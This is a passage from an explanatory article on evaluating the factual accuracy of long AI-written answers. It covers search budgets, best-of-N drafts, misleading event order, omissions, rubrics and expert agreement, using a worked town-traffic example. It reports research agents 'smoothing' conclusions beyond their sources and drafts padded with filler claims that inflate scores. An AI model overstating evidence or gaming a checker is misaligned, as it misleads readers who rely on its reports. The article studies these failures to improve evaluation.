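| No reuse of notes | 5.72 | 72.4% | 40.3% |

Each part saved searches without lowering accuracy. Grouping also halved the length of the model's working, from 4,821 tokens to 2,474.

### The risk of judging from memory

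Without a search, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted about 89% of unsupported claims. It could therefore accept true claims at most about 11 percentage points more often than unsupported ones, so the expected scores of two drafts with 80% and 60% true claims would differ by about two points at most.

Larger models did better but still accepted many unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of them in one test and 42% in the other.

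Yet its macro-F1 on the human labels was higher than that of every searching system except EAVer. GPT-4.1 without search also beat the four older checkers on this measure, even though they used GPT-4.1 and could search. Most of them accepted fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did from memory, so they probably scored lower because they rejected more supported ones. The memory-based judge's mistakes may be preferable when deciding what to delete from an answer, but the searching judge's are preferable when the goal is to keep falsehoods out of a briefing.

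Confidence is only a rough guide to when a search is needed. EAVer was right about 85.1% of the claims it marked as high confidence, 67.3% of those it marked as medium and 80.4% of those it marked as low. The paper's explanation is that medium-confidence claims often sound familiar and lead to broad searches, while low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make queries more precise. One medium-confidence example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so pages about it mention both years, and the judge can easily pick the wrong one.

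About 15% of the high-confidence verdicts were wrong. A program that skips searches when the model is confident should therefore still search for evidence on the most important claims, such as the fall in Eastmere's traffic.

### More searches for each claim

A simple calculation shows why extra searches would help less and less. Suppose that decisive evidence exists for 80% of claims and that each search has an independent 60% chance of finding it. After k searches, the share of claims with decisive evidence is

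0.8 × (1 − 0.4^k).

| Searches per claim | Claims with decisive evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 79% |

In the table, the second search adds 19 percentage points and the fifth adds about one. Real searches on the same claim aren't independent, because similar queries return similar pages. *EAVer* found that 23.5% to 66.5% of the links older checkers retrieved were repeats within the same answer. The gains may therefore shrink even faster than in the table, unless later queries are written to find different information.

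The available results are consistent with this. SAFE used more than five times as many searches as VeriScore but had similar macro-F1 scores and a higher false-support rate. When EAVer had to search for every group of claims, its searches nearly doubled, but its macro-F1 fell by about two points and its false-support rate barely changed. Pavlíček and colleagues found that adaptive searching used two to nine times as many calls without a consistent gain.

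None of these comparisons shows how many searches per claim are enough. SAFE and VeriScore also extract claims differently, and removing EAVer's skipping rule adds searches for claims in which the model already had high confidence, where they are least likely to help. A direct test would have the same judge check the same claims with one, two, four and eight searches each. Until someone runs it, a reasonable rule is to search once, and again only if the claim matters and the first results don't settle it.

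### More drafts

The benefit of additional drafts is easier to calculate. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts for a prompt follows a bell curve. The best of two drafts is then, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it.

A selector can't measure quality directly, so it picks the draft with the highest claim score. If that score correlates with quality at ρ, the expected gain is ρ times what it would be if the selector could pick by quality itself. The table uses ρ = 0.5 and VeriScore's 60 calls per draft.

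| Drafts | Gain with a perfect selector | Gain when ρ = 0.5 | Gain per added draft | Calls to check all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 120 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 240 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 480 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 960 |

If quality means the share of true claims and its standard deviation is 4 percentage points, eight drafts raise that share by about 2.8 points. Sixteen drafts raise it by about 3.5 points, but the extra 0.7 points requires another 480 calls.

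A better checker can replace extra drafts. With ρ at 0.7 instead of 0.5, four drafts give a gain of 0.72, about the same as eight drafts with the weaker checker. That improvement would justify spending up to twice as much on checking each draft.

The calculation assumes that the drafts are independent samples from the same model and that the score is as informative about the best drafts as about average ones. Padding can break the second assumption, because drafts full of filler claims may get the highest scores. The gain also depends on how much the drafts vary. If the standard deviation is only one point, choosing among eight drafts adds at most 0.7 points, and readers have to wait longer for the answer.

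### Dividing a fixed budget

Money spent on checking can't also pay for more drafts or better sources. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, studied part of this trade-off on problems with known answers. They compared two kinds of verifier: a small model that read a solution once and gave it a score, and a large model that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

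Writing 32 solutions to a problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition took about 2.0 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the small model added 2% to that. Checking each solution once with the large model took 3.1 × 10^16, over 50% more than writing them.

| Selection from 32 solutions | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 51.9% |
| Highest score from the small model | 60.8% |
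| Most common answer | 66.6% |
| Scores combined with agreement | 69.1% |

On its own, the small model chose worse than a simple vote, but combining the two improved on the vote with very little extra computing. This combination beat the large verifier at budgets below about 2.2 × 10^16 operations, because nearly all the computing went into writing more solutions. At larger budgets, more solutions added little and the large verifier did better.

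The balance is different for long factual answers, such as briefings, which rarely have one final answer to vote on. The attempt to score answers without listing their claims failed on new examples. VeriScore also needs 60 calls to check a draft that a model can write in one.

Suppose a council can afford eight full checks and drafts cost almost nothing to write. It could check eight drafts once each, or check fewer drafts several times each and average each draft's scores. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the standard deviation is 4 points for the drafts' true scores and 8 points for the checker's random error. It assumes that the errors in repeated checks are independent.

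| Use of eight checks | Average gain in true score |
|---|---|
| Eight drafts, checked once | 2.5 points |
| Four drafts, checked twice | 2.4 points |
| Two drafts, checked four times | 1.6 points |

Eight drafts are barely better than four. When an agent does its own research, writing a draft might take as much work as checking it. In that case, writing four drafts and checking each three times takes the same total work as writing eight and checking each once, and gains slightly more, at 2.7 points. That advantage would be smaller if the judge repeated its mistakes from one check to the next.

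Neither calculation includes the cost of finding sources. It makes sense to do some of the searching before drafting, because every draft and check can use the results. If nobody finds the notice that dates Eastmere's charge to 2019, all the drafts may give the wrong year. But a checker that relies only on the writer's sources will accept any error in them, so it also makes sense to save some searches for the checking stage.

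With 100 searches, for example, Calder Bay could divide the work as follows:

| Step | Searches |
|---|---|
| Collect sources before writing | 40 |
| Write four drafts from those sources | 0 |
| Check the drafts against the sources, and search for claims they don't settle | 16 |
| Check the chosen draft again with a different judge and new searches | 23 |
| Look further into claims the decision depends on | 21 |

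Sixteen searches are enough if the four drafts share 15 of their 23 claims, which leaves 47 different claims, and the collected sources settle about two thirds of those. If the sources settle fewer, the council could drop one draft before cutting the final searches, since that lowers the expected gain by only about a fifth.

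## What can be wrong with an answer whose claims are all supported?

Suppose Calder Bay's council wants less traffic in its centre by next summer and asks a model whether to charge cars to enter. The model replies:

> Eastmere began charging cars to enter its centre in March 2019. Bus journeys in the town rose by a fifth. Traffic in the centre fell by 14% in the first year. A charge would therefore cut traffic in Calder Bay by about 14%. The council should put number-plate cameras on every road into the centre, as Eastmere did.

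A checker that skips predictions and advice, as VeriScore does, would extract four claims from the answer, about the start date, the bus journeys, the fall in traffic and Eastmere's cameras. If the search finds support for all four, the answer has a factual precision of 100%, but it could still mislead the council in five ways.

| Fault | In the answer | What the council needed to know |
|---|---|---|
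| Decisive fact left out | Nothing about who controls the roads | A national agency owns the main road through Calder Bay, and the council has no power to charge drivers for using it |
| Misleading order | The rise in bus journeys follows the charge | The rise came in 2018, when Eastmere opened a new bus station |
| Dropped qualification | The 14% fall, without comment | Roadworks closed a main route for four months of that year, so the charge may have had a smaller effect |
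| Conclusion that doesn't follow | Calder Bay would see the same fall | Eastmere had a new ring road for drivers to use instead, and Calder Bay has none |
| Advice that doesn't fit | Cameras on every road | Eastmere took three years to install its cameras |

Restoring lost context when splitting the answer could expose the second fault. If the splitter wrote that bus journeys rose "after the charge began", the judge could reject the claim. But the answer doesn't state that timing outright, so a careful splitter might well leave it out.

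### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie around accounts that mislead by changing the order of true events. In one of their examples, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version includes only events that happened, but it moves the outing to the start, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

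The researchers produced the false versions in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits an accurate summary of a book or television episode into a chronological list of events.
2. A program shuffles the list by a set amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new summary, adding one event at a time. The instructions tell it that each event happened after the ones before it.

The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair, or 10%. At the easiest of four levels, 80% to 90% of pairs are reversed, and at the hardest, 5% to 15%. The test has 1,303 summaries, each with a false version at every level. Two people reviewed 200 of the false versions. At least 94% at each level passed each of three checks: the meaning had changed, the events were intact and the text read smoothly.

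The next table shows roughly how often each checker scored an accurate summary above a false one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing because it gave nearly all the summaries high scores. FActScore and the whole-text judge both used GPT-4o-mini, so the 14-point gap between them comes from the method, not the model.

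DoveScore is the researchers' own method. It separates *event facts*, which happen at some point in time, from *descriptive facts*, which don't depend on order. After checking each fact against the source, it sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the answer. The score is

α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where E and D are the shares of event and descriptive facts that are correct, O is the share of event pairs in the right order, and α is the share of all facts that are events.

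Three claims in the Eastmere answer are about events (the charge, the rise in bus journeys and the fall in traffic), and the claim about the cameras can count as a descriptive fact. All four are correct, so E and D are both 1. One of the three event pairs is in the wrong order, so O is 2/3. With α at 0.75, the score is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 = 0.75, while ordinary precision is 1.

DoveScore did much better than FActScore, but it beat the whole-text judge by only one point on average and did slightly worse than it at the hardest level. The formula may be part of the reason, since with ten events, reversing one pair out of 45 lowers O only to 0.98, even if the order of those two events determines who was to blame. DoveScore's advantage over a whole-text judge is that it can show which events are out of order.

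A small model from 2024 wrote all of MontageLie's false stories, and they retell fiction, so the results may differ for policy briefings and newer checkers. Putting events in the correct order also doesn't show that one caused another. Traffic in Eastmere fell after the charge began, but the roadworks may explain part of the fall.

### Conclusions stronger than the sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) examines something close to the third and fourth faults. It calls a claim *smoothed* if the claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the whole conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence justifies. A smoothed claim can pass an ordinary check because a judge may stop once it finds a supporting passage.

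Their method, SmoothScore, looks for evidence on both sides:

1. A model extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches the report's cited documents for supporting evidence. A second agent searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion.
3. The system groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together.
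4. A judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe.

For the 14% fall in traffic, the first agent would find the traffic count, and the second would find the roadworks if a cited document mentions them.

The researchers tested seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks. These are the results for the largest, ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research:

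| System | Conclusions with material smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Three kinds of conclusion came up repeatedly. Some combined separate findings that nobody had tested together, such as three ways of speeding up a model. Others turned a result from one setting into a general rule. A third group was worded too conclusively, such as the claim in one report that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that differs between institutions, when the sources showed only that it reduces the problem. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising tended to produce more conclusions like these, perhaps because they push the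 agent to pick a side.

The percentages are rough. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time. The judge gave the same score as one of them on 56% and was within a point on 93%. But that person agreed with only 62% of the judge's "materially smoothed" ratings, so the true rates could be noticeably lower. The judge also comes from the same company as the two systems that did best, which may have helped them.

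One cause seems to be that agents read little of what they cite. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts, which can leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again, this time with the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

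| Condition | Luna, material smoothing | Sonnet 5, material smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions added | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents supplied | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The two changes worked much better together than separately. The new reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, so they didn't have less content. In the cases the researchers describe, the main message stayed the same, but the model added limits and dropped conclusive language that the sources didn't justify.

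Smoothing also occurs when a model has only one document to summarise. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. The summaries written by language models were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as those written by humans.

### Why omissions are harder to find than errors

A checker can look up a false date, but the answer doesn't say who owns Calder Bay's main road, so there is no claim about ownership to check. To notice the omission, the checker must already know that a good answer would mention who controls the road.

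*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares the two tasks by having models review answer keys for 240 vocabulary questions. Some keys had two wrong answers added, and others had two correct answers removed.

| Model | Wrong answers found | Missing answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% |

The largest model found more of the missing answers, but it proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions to each key that was already complete.

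The same gap appears in medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and write notes for doctors. In *One note in three* (2026), judges read both the transcript and the note. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with missing content. Rewording the judges' instructions didn't help with the amount of computing such judges normally have.

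*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) argues that judges do better when the task gives them something concrete to point to. With a prompt restructured this way and more room to reason, a judge caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of those without one. It caught 58.9% of the omissions the benchmark rated critical.

These judges could check for omissions against the transcript, which contains everything the note could have left out. A checker of open-ended answers lacks this advantage, because no single document covers everything that Calder Bay's council should consider.

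Knowing the common kinds of omission may help a little. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight in news stories, including missing background, comparisons, consequences and viewpoints. A checker could turn these into standard questions, such as "What are the consequences?" That question might lead it to look into the cost of cameras, but probably not into who owns one road.

An omission may be fairly easy to repair once someone finds it. According to *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), missing background is the main reason that news headlines mislead, and adding it is often enough to fix them. Headlines that suggest a false cause or order of events more often need rewriting.

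### Who writes the checklist?

The usual way to look for omissions is to list in advance what an answer should contain. This list is called a rubric. For Calder Bay, the rubric might include the council's legal powers, the cost, the time needed and the routes drivers could use instead, none of which the example answer covers.

The rubric can miss points its author doesn't know about. A transport lawyer would probably include legal powers. A model that compiled the rubric from articles about Eastmere might not, because Eastmere's council owned its roads and the question never came up there. The answer would then have the same gap as the rubric and could get full marks.

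Models already write many of these lists. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions, uses a Claude model to collect the points that each answer should cover. In DeepResearchEval, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the criteria for each task, set their weights and grade the reports. Google's research agent ranked first of nine. To test for bias, they had GPT-5 grade the reports too, and it also ranked Google's agent first. But GPT-5 seems to have used Gemini's criteria, so this tested for bias in the grading but not in the criteria.

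Even rubrics written by experts mostly cover what an answer should include. Mahmoud and colleagues found that items of this kind carry 76% of the weight in HealthBench, a set of medical rubrics written by physicians. The share was somewhat higher in the automatically generated rubrics they used for training. They suggest this is because it is easier to list the facts an answer needs than every way it could mislead. After training, their model satisfied 42.5% of the items about what to include, up from 27.6%, but the figure for items about accuracy and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims, which a claim check might have caught.

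Searching for evidence against an answer's conclusions can recover some missing content without a list. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the evidence SmoothScore had collected and asked them to revise their reports. On ResearcherBench's expert-written rubrics, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, compared with only 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without the evidence. But SmoothScore uses only the documents a report cites, so it would miss who owns Calder Bay's main road if none of those documents mentioned it.

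### How claim scores relate to overall quality

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested whether automatic scores match experts' preferences. They used the four scores in ScholarQA-CS2:

- **Rubric coverage** is the share of expected points that a report includes.
- **Relevance** is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support.
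- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.

Five experts ranked reports from different systems, three at a time, with ties allowed. This gave 600 comparisons between pairs of reports, each judged by two experts. The table shows how often the automatic scores agreed with the experts. Random guessing would agree about a third of the time, because each comparison had three possible outcomes: either report could win, or they could tie.

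| Automatic score | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Rubric coverage | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 59.0% |
| Citation recall | 41.9% | 58.4% |
| Relevance | 34.5% | 35.2% |

The experts agreed with each other on only 55% of pairs, so no score could have matched them much more often. Many of their disagreements were mild, with one expert declaring a tie and the other picking a winner. Giving half credit for these raises their agreement to 83%.

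The two citation scores are the closest of the four to a claim score, though they test only the cited sources. Where the experts agreed, the citation scores predicted their choice better than rubric coverage did. They also did better in two smaller tests, where experts judged questions close to their own field or questions they had written. Citation precision matched their preferences on 53% and 49% of pairs, compared with 25% for rubric coverage in both. These tests had only 60 and 75 pairs, but they suggest that experts do care whether sources support the claims.

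However, no single score was a good substitute for an expert's judgement. The experts valued different things, and one might care most about coverage and another about citations. The combined score also matched the experts' rankings of systems better than their rankings of individual reports, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.25, where 1 means the same order. The weaker correlation for reports is a problem for best-of-N, where a program has to choose between individual drafts.

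DeepResearchEval scores facts and overall quality separately, and the two often diverge:

| System | Statements marked right | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 82.3% (1st of 9) | 5.95 (8th) |
| Gemini | 76.6% (2nd) | 8.51 (1st) |
| DeepSeek | 76.4% (3rd) | 5.25 (9th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% (8th) | 7.53 (2nd) |

Across all nine systems, the two rankings are almost unrelated (the correlation is about −0.08). This is partly because Wang and colleagues told the model that wrote the task-specific criteria to leave out factual accuracy, which the fact check covers. The quality score therefore can't show how much readers would mind the errors. But the results do show that a system can write thorough, readable reports in which many statements can't be confirmed, and that the reverse is also possible. Most of the statements not marked right were marked unknown rather than wrong.

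### When a partial check is worth having

A claim check is still worth doing despite these faults, mainly because it covers something readers can't easily judge for themselves. Calder Bay's council knows its own deadline and may notice that three years is too long to wait for cameras. But it can't tell from reading the answer whether 14% is the right figure or whether the charge began in 2019. When an invented figure could do serious harm, finding it is useful even if the checker does nothing else.

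Other kinds of grading can also miss factual errors, as the rubrics did with Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model. Wang and colleagues similarly explain that they keep their fact check separate because it needs outside evidence that a quality score doesn't use.

The value of checking claims depends on how many of an answer's faults are false statements. More than half the claims in some small models' biographies lacked support, so the check addresses the main problem there. For clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Even a perfect check of what those notes contained would have missed most of the errors. Hwang and colleagues found, in an early review, that research agents strayed off topic more often than they made things up.

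Claim checking may remove a smaller share of serious faults as models improve. Suppose an average answer has two false claims and two other serious faults, such as an omission and a conclusion that doesn't follow. A perfect claim check would remove half of the faults. If a newer model makes only one false claim in every four answers, but each answer still has two other faults, the same check would remove about 11%.
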